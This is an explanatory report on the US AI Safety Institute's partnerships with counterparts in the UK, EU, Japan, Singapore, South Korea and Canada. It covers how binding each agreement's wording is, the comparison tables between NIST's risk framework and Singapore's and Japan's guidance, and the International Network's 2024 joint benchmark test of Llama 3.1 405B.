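# The US AI Safety Institute's bilateral partnerships with Canada, Japan, Singapore and other countries

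## The institutes and the kinds of agreement between them

The US AI Safety Institute is a small government office that tests advanced AI models and writes guidance on how to test them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and has had three names since the Biden administration announced it in November 2023. During its first year or so, it formed partnerships with similar bodies abroad, including those of the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Singapore. The governments recorded these partnerships in several ways, from a signed memorandum to a paragraph in a summit statement, and mostly stated what they intended to do.

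### What the institutes do and why they want partners

An AI safety institute gives a government its own technical staff to evaluate the most capable AI models. In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the Washington think tank CSIS described three jobs for the institutes: researching the risks of these models, testing them (ideally before release), and issuing guidance for industry and public bodies. Most institutes cannot compel anyone to act. Of the ten bodies CSIS compared, only the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, was also a regulator.

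The first reason for the institutes to work together is to agree on testing methods. AI testing is a young science, and in late 2024 specialists had not agreed on what counts as a "frontier" model or a "secure" system, or even on how to test one properly. If two institutes test the same model in slightly different ways, they can get different results, and neither government will know which to believe.

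Staff are also scarce. CSIS found that the more established institutes each employed about 20 to 30 people, most of them technical experts, and had annual budgets of around $10 million. Institutes this small gain a good deal by dividing up the work, although cooperation takes staff time too.

Access to models is spread less evenly than staff. Hemmadi (2024) reported in *U.S., U.K. AI Safety Institutes to jointly develop tests* that by April 2024 the British government had commitments from eight developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, to open their technology to testing. Later that year Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US institute, claimed commitments from all the leading developers. A country with few large AI developers of its own has less to bargain with, and a partnership with Washington or London may improve its access only a little. CSIS warned that the law may stop institutes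 from sharing sensitive information about models, and since developers give the US institute access voluntarily, their consent presumably matters too.

Another hope is that one government will accept another's test results. If ten jurisdictions each require their own safety tests, a company must run ten sets of them, and the differences become a barrier to trade. CSIS emphasized this point in a paper written with financial support from Microsoft. It also argued that the United States had a particular interest in shaping common practice, because most of the companies that would have to follow it are American.

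### The US institute and its counterparts

The US AI Safety Institute became operational in early 2024. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that it would be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. It stayed within NIST (2025). Its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), dates from autumn 2026. On 29 September, President Trump signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on 12 October.

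The office has remained small despite its name changes. Congress's explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, allots it "up to" $10 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its funding at $11.0 million, less than one per cent of NIST's $1.85 billion, and describes a request to raise it to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027.

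The US institute also has a weak legal basis. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says that it tests models under "voluntary agreements" with developers. In late June 2026 a House committee was still only advancing a bill to write the office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without a statute, the institute and any promises it has made to foreign partners depend on the priorities of whoever runs the Commerce Department.

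The UK institute also dates from November 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to CSIS's sources, its budget is about £50 million ($65 million) a year, roughly six times the US institute's budget for 2026. The British government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

Japan set up its institute in February 2024. Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency, and its work involves 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations, according to a slide deck from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025). Many of its staff are on loan from government and private companies.

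In May 2024, Singapore designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. The centre has a S$50 million grant that began in October 2022 and covers all its work on trust technologies, not just AI safety. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* explains that the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, handles partnerships with other institutes, so foreign governments will mostly deal with the agency rather than the centre.

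The Canadian institute opened in November 2024 within the federal department for innovation, science and economic development. That April, the government had pledged it C$50 million (about US$36 million) over five years.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is also abbreviated as CAISI, so it shared an acronym with the American body from June 2025 until the autumn of 2026. Older American documents still use that acronym. A reader who knows only the American CAISI could mistake a mention of "CAISI and Singapore" for evidence of an active US partnership, when it may refer to an evaluation that the Singapore institute ran with the Canadian one.

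### What kind of promise each document makes

The most formal document in use is the signed memorandum, in which ministers or heads of agencies describe what the two sides intend to do. On 1 April 2024, Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then UK Technology Secretary, signed one in Washington that allows their institutes to share researchers and information. Such a memorandum is normally not a treaty. Neither side can take the other to court over it, and its force is political and comes from a named minister having signed it. Each side usually pays its own costs.

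Some memoranda set a term or a notice period. Others last until one side loses interest or the two governments sign something newer. The Technology Prosperity Deals that the Trump administration signed with the UK, Japan and South Korea in 2025 are also memoranda, but a newer text does not necessarily cancel an older one.

A jointly issued fact sheet is a weaker form of agreement. After a visit or a round of talks, two governments publish an agreed list of what they discussed and what they plan to do. The fact sheet is usually unsigned, and it binds neither government. Unlike a fact sheet issued by one government alone, it shows that both accepted the wording. There is nothing to withdraw from, but the list becomes outdated if the next meeting produces a different one or if the governments stop meeting.

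Fact sheets sometimes mention money. In NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International…*, the US government announced "more than $11 million" in November 2024 for research on synthetic content (AI-made images, audio and text). The total combined money that each donor had decided to spend separately, under its own rules. The American aid agency USAID designated $3.8 million for a wider programme that included such research, Australia's science agency pledged about $1.4 million a year, and South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years. The remaining $4.25 million came from two philanthropies and a fund run with AI developers. These amounts add up to about $11.3 million only if the Australian and Korean pledges are counted for a single year.

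Leaders' statements are often the most loosely worded agreements. The most important one for the institutes is the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the leaders of ten countries and the European Union issued at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. They listed steps that their cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models and creating tests together, and expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. The text contains no budget, duration or exit clause. On the same day, the UK government told the press that the agreement "has committed nations to work together" to launch that network, which is much stronger than the wording the leaders had agreed to.

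Such a statement never formally expires, but it becomes dated as the people who made it leave office. The British government's website now marks the Seoul text as published under the Sunak government, which left office less than two months after the summit.

The last kind of link between the institutes is shared membership in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which is based on a founding document that the members adopted as a group.

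### From bilateral deals to the Network

At the signing with Donelan, Raimondo said that she expected more bilateral deals, creating "a global network of AI safety", as Hemmadi reported. Seven weeks later, as the Seoul summit opened, she announced that the Department of Commerce would help launch the network and would bring the institutes together in the San Francisco area before the end of the year. The network was to "strengthen and expand on" the US institute's previously announced collaborations with the institutes of the UK, Japan, Canada and Singapore and with the EU's AI Office, according to the department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, also described the Seoul Statement as building on existing bilateral agreements.

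Her list of "previously announced collaborations" included one with a Canadian institute that did not yet exist. Canada had promised it in April 2024 but did not open it until November.

The Commerce and State Departments hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, and the US institute served as the Network's first chair. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. This was the group that had issued the Seoul Statement, without Germany and Italy and with the addition of Kenya.

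In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), the members called the Network a "forum" for technical expertise and chose four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, with members sharing the most relevant results
- common practices for testing, which may include joint tests
- shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results
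- the inclusion of countries at all levels of development

Almost every commitment in the statement begins with "we plan" and is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement sets no membership fee and no procedure for leaving. It also does not require members to accept each other's test results, so the San Francisco meeting added no legal backing to the hope that they would. Governance was also unsettled, and the Americans announced that members would use the meeting to discuss structure and how often to meet.

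In August 2025 the Japanese institute still listed the United States as the network's chair and the UK as its secretariat. That December, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the UK's new role as "Network Coordinator" and names no chair. The ten members stayed the same, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) still listed the United States among them two months later.

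### Why membership is not a bilateral partnership

In a bilateral partnership, two governments choose their own subjects and can cooperate as far as their laws and companies allow. The US–UK memorandum, for instance, provides for sharing researchers, while the Network's mission statement has no similar provision. Confidential matters are probably also easier to handle between two institutes, since anything shared with the whole Network has to comply with ten sets of rules. However, CSIS considered bilateral cooperation useful but limited in scope, and expected the savings from dividing work to come mainly from the larger group.

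Membership in the Network lets an institute take part in its discussions but entitles it to very little from any particular member. A country can also be a member without having an institute. When the Network began, neither Kenya nor Australia had said clearly whether it would set one up.

Members of the Network also work in small groups, which need not include the United States. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists tests that it ran separately with the Japanese, Canadian and Korean institutes. These bilateral projects are not evidence that any of the four has a working partnership with the United States. A paper published jointly by all ten members is not evidence of a bilateral partnership either. It shows, for example, that American and Canadian officials belong to the same group and agreed on a text. Establishing whether the US and Canadian institutes work as a pair requires a document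 or result from the two of them.

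## What the United States and its partners agreed in 2023 and 2024

As far as the public record shows, the United Kingdom is the only partner that signed a memorandum with the Biden administration on working with the US institute. Officials included a sentence or a paragraph about the institutes in longer texts with the European Union, Japan and Singapore on trade, technology or diplomacy. South Korea got a working group on AI in which the US institute has no stated role, and there appears to be no bilateral agreement with Canada. The British text is the most detailed, so it is a useful standard for judging the others.

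### The United Kingdom

Raimondo and Donelan signed the US–UK memorandum on 1 April 2024, five months after their governments announced the two institutes. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), published the next day, is the most detailed public account of the memorandum. It is a summary of the "key elements", so the signed text may contain more.

The general aim is an "interoperable programme of work", which presumably means that each institute should be able to use the other's methods and results. More specifically, the institutes intend to:

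- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
- collaborate on technical research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information "across the breadth of their activities", as far as national laws and contracts allow

The joint test is the easiest of these for an outsider to check, because it is a specific activity with a minimum number. It is also easy to carry out, since it uses a publicly accessible model, which the institutes could in principle test without early access from a developer. The summary gives no date for the test and does not require the institutes to publish their findings.

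The reference to contracts may be the most important item on the list. The memorandum does not override any voluntary agreement with a developer that bars the US institute from passing on what it learns. How much the two institutes can share about the newest models therefore depends largely on what each has negotiated with the companies.

The institutes intend only to "explore" staff exchanges. They could do that in one meeting and then decide against any exchanges.

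Ministers and officials described the memorandum more boldly in public. In *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the U.S. Department of Commerce described the partnership as taking effect immediately, with both countries "sharing vital information" about the capabilities and risks of AI models. But it used the cautious words "intend" and "exploring" for the joint test and the staff exchanges.

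In *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, Donelan went further and described an agreement to "share model access" and "enable expert talent transfers". Shared access would be valuable because it could let one institute test an unreleased model that a company had shown only to the other. But the official summary does not mention shared access, and Donelan left it out of the list she gave Parliament two weeks later, in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The summary and the list match almost word for word, so they are probably the better guide to what she and Raimondo signed. Donelan also told Parliament that the institutes were already working together to align their scientific approaches.

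The two governments also pledged, "individually and jointly", to develop similar collaborations with other countries and to work with them on international standards for safety testing. Within ten weeks the United States had issued texts with the EU, Japan and Singapore, none of them very similar to the British one.

### The European Union

Four days after the London deal, American cabinet members and European commissioners met in Leuven, Belgium, for the sixth session of the US–EU Trade and Technology Council. They announced that the US institute and the EU's AI Office had "committed to establishing a Dialogue", according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024). The dialogue would let them exchange scientific information on topics such as benchmarks, potential risks and future technological trends. The leaders of the two bodies had already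 briefed each other on their mandates.

"Committed" is firmer than the British memorandum's "intend", but the two sides committed only to talk. The statement contains nothing about joint tests, staff exchanges or information on particular models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024) records that they opened the dialogue in Washington on 11 July.

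Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reported after the Leuven meeting that the two bodies would "work together on tools to evaluate artificial intelligence models". The statement does not quite support this. According to the statement, the cooperation would help carry out an existing US–EU roadmap on evaluation and measurement tools, which it described as essential for limiting the divergence between US and EU AI rules. An outside reader could easily mistake that for a plan to build tools together.

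A practical reason for keeping to general science may be that developers who voluntarily show the US institute a model would have reason to object if the findings reached a regulator such as the AI Office. The UK institute was probably an easier partner because it is not a regulator.

### Japan

On 10 April 2024, during Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's official visit to Washington, the American and Japanese governments issued two texts that mention the institutes. The *United States-Japan Joint Leaders' Statement*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions them in only one sentence. In it, Kishida and President Biden said they were committed to "strengthening collaboration between the national AI Safety Institutes" and to advancing the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 effort to agree on guidelines for AI developers. They did not describe the existing collaboration or how they would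 strengthen it.

The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *Japan Official Visit with State Dinner to the United States* (2024), is more informative. The two countries "plan to support each other in establishing national AI Safety Institutes", and they committed to future collaboration, including on "interoperable standards, methods, and evaluations for AI safety". Both institutes already existed but were very new, so the promised support could only have meant help in getting started. The subjects resemble those in the British memorandum, but the fact sheet doesn't mention any particular activity, such as a test, that the institutes would carry out together.

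The governments described the contents of the fact sheet as "political understandings" and plans for further cooperation. They also pledged to work together to reduce the harms of AI-generated content, including through technical research and standards, but did not assign this work to the institutes.

The United States and Japan could have chosen a more formal instrument for cooperation on AI safety. In their statement, Biden and Kishida celebrated a memorandum of cooperation on quantum computing between NIST, the US institute's parent agency, and Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. The fact sheet also welcomes a memorandum on AI for science between Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and the Japanese research institute RIKEN. NIST apparently signed no memorandum with a Japanese body on AI safety at the time, perhaps because the Japanese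 AI safety institute was only about two months old.

No such memorandum seems to have followed in the rest of 2024. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) lists eleven key events and actions. They include a comparison of Japanese guidelines with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, but no agreement with the US institute. The report separately lists the United States among about a dozen governments with which the institute held discussions. It would probably have mentioned a bilateral memorandum, so the omission is fairly good evidence that the two institutes were working only from the April texts.

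### Singapore

The United States and Singapore began cooperating on AI before either country had an AI safety institute. In October 2023 the two governments launched a dialogue on critical and emerging technologies in Washington. The White House announced that they were setting up an AI Governance Working Group to advance "shared principles for safe, trustworthy, and responsible AI innovation". The group would complement existing US voluntary commitments on AI and a possible international code of conduct. It was a forum for policy and had no stated role in testing models.

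The U.S. Department of Commerce's fact sheet *U.S.-Singapore Shared Principles and Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers the AI roundtable that Raimondo and Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, led on 5 June. According to the fact sheet, the US institute and the Digital Trust Centre "are planning important collaborations on advancing the science of AI safety", which would form "a crucial linkage" in a global network of institutes. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information published the same text, apart from the spelling, as *US Singapore Shared Principles and Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Neither government explained what the collaborations were.

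The fact sheet is more definite about the parent bodies. NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority "will continue" to exchange best practices on AI governance frameworks. They also intend to compare their frameworks for generative AI and to explore cooperation on testing, guidelines and benchmarks. In practice, this work may not be very distinct from the institutes' own, because each institute is closely tied to its parent body. Results may therefore appear under the name of either institute or either parent body.

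Raimondo issued a second joint statement that day, with Singapore's trade minister, Gan Kim Yong. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *2024 U.S.-Singapore Partnership for Growth and Innovation Ministerial Meeting* (2024) covers AI at some length, including the governance group and the comparison of frameworks, but does not mention the institutes. Officials chose their verbs loosely. Raimondo and Gan announced that the governments "would explore" a talent programme called AI Talent Bridge, while in the fact sheet on the roundtable with Teo, they "will also seek to launch" it.

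The same caution applies to the digital roadmap that the two countries released eight weeks later. According to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S. - Singapore Digital Economic Cooperation Roadmap* (2024), the institutes "are exploring collaborations on the science of AI safety". The change from "planning" to "exploring" may only reflect a different group of drafters, although it looks like a step backwards. The roadmap adds one concrete task, which is to work together in support of the Network's launch in San Francisco that autumn. After that multilateral event, the two institutes had no specific joint task left in writing.

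### South Korea

The United States and South Korea also agreed to cooperate on AI, but through other parts of government. In December 2023 their national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Cho Tae-yong, opened a technology dialogue in Seoul. The White House's *Launching the U.S.-ROK Next Generation Critical and Emerging Technologies Dialogue* (2023) lists a new AI Working Group among the dialogue's results. The group would work on international standards, joint research and making the two countries' AI policies compatible. The governments also planned a memorandum on technology standards between NIST and the Korean Agency for Technology and Standards.

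The Biden administration had announced the US institute a month earlier, but the fact sheet does not mention it. The Korean ministries for science and foreign affairs launched the working group with the United States on 12 April 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Staff from the US institute may well have taken part, though the text did not require them to.

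In June 2024, Raimondo and her Japanese and South Korean counterparts issued a joint statement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Japan-Republic of Korea-United States Commerce and Industry Ministerial Meeting*. They saw a need "to deepen discussions" on interoperable standards, methods and evaluations for AI safety. They took the list of subjects from the US–Japan fact sheet but committed to less, since the United States and Japan had promised in April to collaborate on them, not just discuss them. The ministers also welcomed the work of the American and Japanese institutes, though South Korea had not yet opened its own.

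### Canada

There is no sign of a public agreement between the US and Canadian institutes from this period. An agreement mentioned only in the record of a meeting between leaders or ministers would be easy to miss, but a signed memorandum would probably have been mentioned in more places.

The belief that there was a partnership seems to come from the list of existing collaborations that the U.S. Department of Commerce gave in May 2024 and the trade news site GovConExec repeated. The list is weak evidence because the Canadian institute had not yet opened, and because the list also included Singapore two weeks before the American and Singaporean governments issued a fact sheet describing their institutes as still "planning" to collaborate. The department evidently counted quite early contacts as collaborations.

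The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) announces that the new body will work with foreign institutes "as part of the new International Network". It assigns the National Research Council to run projects that involve other institutes, which gave Canada a channel for joint work with the United States, but it does not announce any such work.

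Two weeks later, officials prepared a briefing note for the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, in case members of Parliament asked about the institute. The note, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), includes lines for use "if pressed on international collaboration". They cover the safety summits, the Network and joint projects with other members. The note doesn't mention an agreement with the United States, although that would have been the obvious example to give.

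The closest thing to a US–Canada commitment is in a joint statement by Canada and the UK. While Donelan was still in office, she and Champagne announced a partnership between their countries, recorded in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. They added that their two institutes "also intend to collaborate with the US AISI" on research into "systemic AI safety", meaning the protection of the social systems in which people use AI. The United States may have agreed to this beforehand, but the statement records only British and Canadian intentions.

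Formally, the relationship between the United States and Canada rested on two multilateral documents: the Seoul Statement, which the UK government published, and the founding document of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Canada has since signed memoranda on AI safety with Australia and South Korea, so it does not object to bilateral agreements in principle.

Australia, France and Kenya were not on the Commerce Department's list of collaborations in May 2024. Their documented links to the US institute in this period also seem to be through the Network and, for Australia and France, the Seoul statement.

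### What the wording means in practice

Officials tend to write "intend" instead of "shall" when they do not want a text to be binding. The summary of the British memorandum repeatedly uses "intend", while the European and Japanese texts use "committed", which sounds stronger. Ranking the partnerships by these verbs alone would put them in the wrong order.

The agreements differ in how easily an outsider could tell that the two sides had failed. If the American and British institutes never tested a model together, they would clearly not have done what they agreed to do, but without a deadline they could always say the test was still to come. The European promise would have failed if nobody had held a dialogue. "Future collaboration" with Japan is so broad that a single phone call about evaluations might count. The Singaporean wording is the safest for both governments because "are planning"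 and "are exploring" describe what the institutes were doing at the time, so they could have stopped the next day without breaking a promise.

The wording also affects what a partner can reasonably ask for. A British official asking how the US institute had tested a model could point to the clause on sharing information, and the Americans would need a reason to refuse, such as a contract. A Japanese or Singaporean official asking the same question would be relying on goodwill. That may be enough between small groups of specialists who know each other, but it is less dependable when the staff or their political superiors change.

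None of these texts gives the institutes a budget for joint work or requires them to report on it. Several of them contain figures and dates on other subjects, so the omission was not simply the style of such documents. The American and Korean governments expected to support at least $10 million of joint research in biotechnology. The United States and Japan set a deadline of June 2024 for the first meeting of a working group on ship repair. The EU and the United States intended to extend two arrangements on semiconductors for three years, and the roadmap with Singapore schedules a training programme on AI in cities to start in February 2025.

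The likeliest explanation is that the institutes were too new to have projects ready for a date or a price.

| Partner | Document | Date | Who signed or issued it | What it gives the institutes to do | Deadline, budget or reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Memorandum of understanding | 1 April 2024 | Signed by Raimondo and Donelan | Develop a shared approach to evaluations; run at least one joint test; collaborate on research; share information; explore staff exchanges | None in the published summary |
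| European Union | Trade and Technology Council statement | 5 April 2024 | US cabinet members and European commissioners | Set up a dialogue to exchange scientific information | None |
| Japan | Leaders' statement | 10 April 2024 | Biden and Kishida | Strengthen collaboration | None |
| Japan | Fact sheet on the official visit | 10 April 2024 | Both governments | Collaborate in future on standards, methods and evaluations, with mutual support in setting up the institutes | None |
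| Singapore | Fact sheet on the technology dialogue | October 2023 | White House, after talks between both governments | Nothing; neither institute existed | None for the AI governance group |
| Singapore | Fact sheet on AI | 5 June 2024 | US Commerce Department and Singapore's communications ministry | "Planning" collaborations on the science of AI safety | None |
| Singapore | Digital roadmap | 31 July 2024 | Both governments | "Exploring" collaborations; support the Network's launch | Launch due in autumn 2024; no budget or reporting duty |
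| South Korea | Fact sheet on the technology dialogue | December 2023 | Both governments, after talks led by Sullivan and Cho | Nothing; sets up a separate AI working group | None for the working group |
| Japan and South Korea | Three-way ministers' statement | 26 June 2024 | Raimondo, Saito Ken and Ahn Duk-geun | Nothing specific; welcomes the US and Japanese institutes' work | Ministers intend to meet yearly; no budget |
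| Canada | No bilateral document known | – | – | A Canada–UK statement mentions planned research with the US institute | – |

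## The joint work on record: framework comparisons, technical meetings and model tests

In October 2023, before the US institute existed, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority completed a table matching their guidance on managing AI risks. This was NIST's first finished work with one of these partners, and it made a similar comparison with Japan in 2024. The US institute's own joint work consists mainly of model tests from the last months of 2024.

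### How NIST compared its guidance with Singapore's and Japan's

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides a company's work on AI risks into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Companies use Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework with a software toolkit, to check their own AI systems against 11 principles, such as transparency and fairness. Both frameworks are voluntary, and AI Verify gives no pass or fail mark.

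A framework comparison, or "crosswalk", is a table in which officials list, beside each item in one framework, the items in the other that deal with the same matter. The first comparison with Singapore, NIST (2023), has 19 rows, one for each category in the American framework. *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*, from the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), says that the officials compared the frameworks down to their individual elements, but that the matches are not one-to-one. For instance, one of AI Verify's accountability items appears beside two NIST categories, one on risk culture and one on engaging with the people involved in a system.

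The officials did not match AI Verify's technical tests to anything in NIST's framework, because the framework has no testing software. A company can still use the test results. For example, it can offer its scores on AI Verify's fairness test as evidence that it has followed NIST's suggestion to measure how performance varies between groups.

At that time AI Verify did not cover generative AI. Singapore expanded it in May 2025 and published a second comparison, NIST (2025), with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the American framework. This table is much more detailed and lists more than 200 suggested actions. None of them has a match under AI Verify's reproducibility principle, which is about being able to trace and repeat a system's results. In the 2023 table, that principle appears in 11 of the 19 rows. The most likely reason is that the American supplement covers the subject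 less than the main framework does, but a company would have to do that part of AI Verify separately.

Neither table is the US institute's work. NIST finished the first one before the Biden administration announced the institute, although a June 2024 presentation, NIST (2024), lists both events under November 2023. The AI Verify Foundation, the Singaporean body that looks after the toolkit, described the second comparison as "continued collaboration with US NIST" and did not mention the institute.

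NIST and the Japanese institute compared the American framework with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and published the results in two parts. The work began in January 2024, a month before the institute was established.

The first part, NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, sets definitions side by side, though some have no counterpart. The Japanese guidelines do not define privacy or explainability and do not clearly mention resilience. The American framework does not define "human-centric" or "ensuring fair competition", both important terms in the Japanese text.

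The second part, NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, compares the two countries' guidance on 39 topics from the playbook that accompanies the American framework. Japan identified the passages in its guidelines that address each topic, and a final column describes similarities and differences. For 33 topics, the entry is "No differences noted", which, according to a footnote, means only that the officials identified no major conceptual difference. This caveat matters because privacy, explainability and resilience all fall under topics with that entry, even though the first part showed that the Japanese guidelines do not define them. The two governments evidently cover the same subjects, but they may not mean the same thing by them.

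The Japanese institute also published a translation of the American framework in July 2024. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, the US Commerce and State Departments checked it to give the two countries a fixed interpretation. Though modest, the translation probably prevented some misunderstandings that a table of section numbers could not.

### One provision in three frameworks

If a company wanted to retire a customer-service chatbot that it runs in the United States, Singapore and Japan, the relevant American provision would be Govern 1.7, on taking AI systems out of service safely. Under this provision, the Generative AI Profile suggests having a way to deactivate the system when necessary and considering matters such as data retention, data leaks and users' emotional attachment to the system.

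The 2025 table matches both actions with item 9.4.1 of AI Verify. Under this item, the company writes a manual for deactivating the model, taking into account data security, retention and leakage, and how much users depend on the model. It also plans how to inform the people affected. The table also matches the second action with item 5.14.1, which covers securely destroying data and models, for example by wiping magnetic storage. The company keeps its manual as evidence for AI Verify, and the same manual would meet most of the American advice. The two lists are so alike that Singapore's drafters probably consulted NIST's.

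For Japan, the concepts table pairs Govern 1.7 with two passages in the appendix for businesses that use AI. This is one of the six topics on which the officials noted a difference. The American framework emphasises mechanisms and responsibilities for retiring the system safely, while the Japanese guidelines focus on what the company must tell stakeholders after the service ends. The company's manual would therefore not be enough in Japan, though its communications plan for Singapore might supply much of what was missing.

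A comparison saves a company some reading and paperwork. When the AI Verify Foundation announced the 2025 comparison, it said the document would make it easier for businesses operating in both countries "to meet their AI safety obligations". But none of the three governments has promised to accept work done under another's framework. NIST warns on its *Crosswalk Documents* page that listing a comparison does not mean that it endorses the other framework or that either framework fully covers the other. The frameworks are also voluntary, so matching them removes no legal duty.

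The Japanese institute saw a further use for the tables. NIST has compared its framework with several others, so a Japanese company could go from its own guidelines to the American framework and from there to AI Verify. This would work as a rough guide, but each match is loose, and after two of them the company could easily end up at an item that has little to do with the original one.

The Japanese institute drew on the comparison for two guides it published in September 2024, one on evaluating AI safety and one on red teaming, which means testing a system by simulating an attacker.

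NIST accepts comparisons from anyone who meets its conditions, so a comparison's presence on its list does not imply a partnership. A Korean standards body supplied one with a South Korean guidebook from December 2024, and Microsoft supplied another. The list includes no comparison with a Canadian framework.

### Technical meetings

Meetings between the institutes are much less well documented than the tables. For instance, there is no obvious public record of a second session of the US–EU dialogue that began in July 2024.

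The Japan AI Safety Institute's slides list two meetings between its staff and their American counterparts in spring 2024. At a Stanford University symposium on 16 April, the directors of the US and UK institutes took part in a panel discussion, and the countries also exchanged opinions. In May, during the Seoul summit, the Japanese institute joined a high-level roundtable and exchanged views with the United States, the UK, the EU, Canada, Germany and others. Both meetings seem to have happened, but the slides don't include what anyone discussed or decided. The dates in the slides also need checking, since the Network's San Francisco meeting is listed as 10–11 November, ten days too early.

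The United States and Singapore planned a meeting of their scientists for September 2024. There appears to be no public confirmation that it took place, but specialists from the two countries' institutes met their British colleagues every week in October and November to run the Network's pilot test.

NIST described the San Francisco meeting as a technical working meeting, at which government experts spent two days with developers, academics and civil society groups discussing AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment. Japan and Singapore co-chaired the session on testing in several languages. The members had just learned from the pilot test how hard reproducibility is to achieve. In a joint statement on risk assessment, they agreed that assessments should have six qualities, including being transparent and reproducible.

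For Canada, these group meetings are the only contact with the US institute that is easy to confirm.

### The Network's pilot test in 2024

The US, UK and Singapore institutes led the first joint test by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in October and November 2024, with input from other members. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, on public benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers), so they did not have to share anything confidential. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the test in full.

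They chose three benchmarks:

- GSM8K, a set of maths word problems at primary-school level
- SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test in which some questions have no answer in the text, so that a model that makes things up will lose marks
- MMMLU, a test of general knowledge in 14 languages

The institutes knew that the first two tests were probably too easy to show differences between strong models. They used them anyway because they wanted to learn how to run a test together, not to discover anything new about Llama. They also tried two software platforms for running tests, Singapore's Moonshot and the UK's Inspect.

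| Institute | Maths problems (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score, %) | Set-up for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No worked examples; model reasons in writing; detailed instructions |
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples; no written reasoning; basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No worked examples; no written reasoning; basic instructions |

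The American and Singaporean teams' first maths scores were 6.5 percentage points apart, though they should have been almost the same. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason in writing before answering, and these two used the same examples.

To find out why, the teams shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the difference to two technical settings. One was the limit on how much the model could write, which can cut the model off before it reaches its answer if set too low. The other was how each team's software extracted the final answer from the text, where a mistake can make a right answer count as wrong. After the teams matched these settings, Singapore's score rose to within 0.2 points of the American one. The British score stayed slightly lower, by a little more than the stated margins of error would explain, but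 the Network regarded the results as aligned.

A government that saw only the first Singaporean score could have concluded that the model was noticeably worse at maths than it was. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the same mistake could make a model look safer than it is. The participants discussed agreeing on methods in advance and registering each experiment's design before running it, which would remove some of these differences but probably not all.

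The gap in reading comprehension was wider, with the American and British scores 9.4 points apart. The score, F1, combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. The gap wasn't due to a mistake, as the teams had deliberately written different prompts to see the effect. The Americans spent extra time refining their instructions and had the model reason in writing, while the British gave it basic instructions and no examples.

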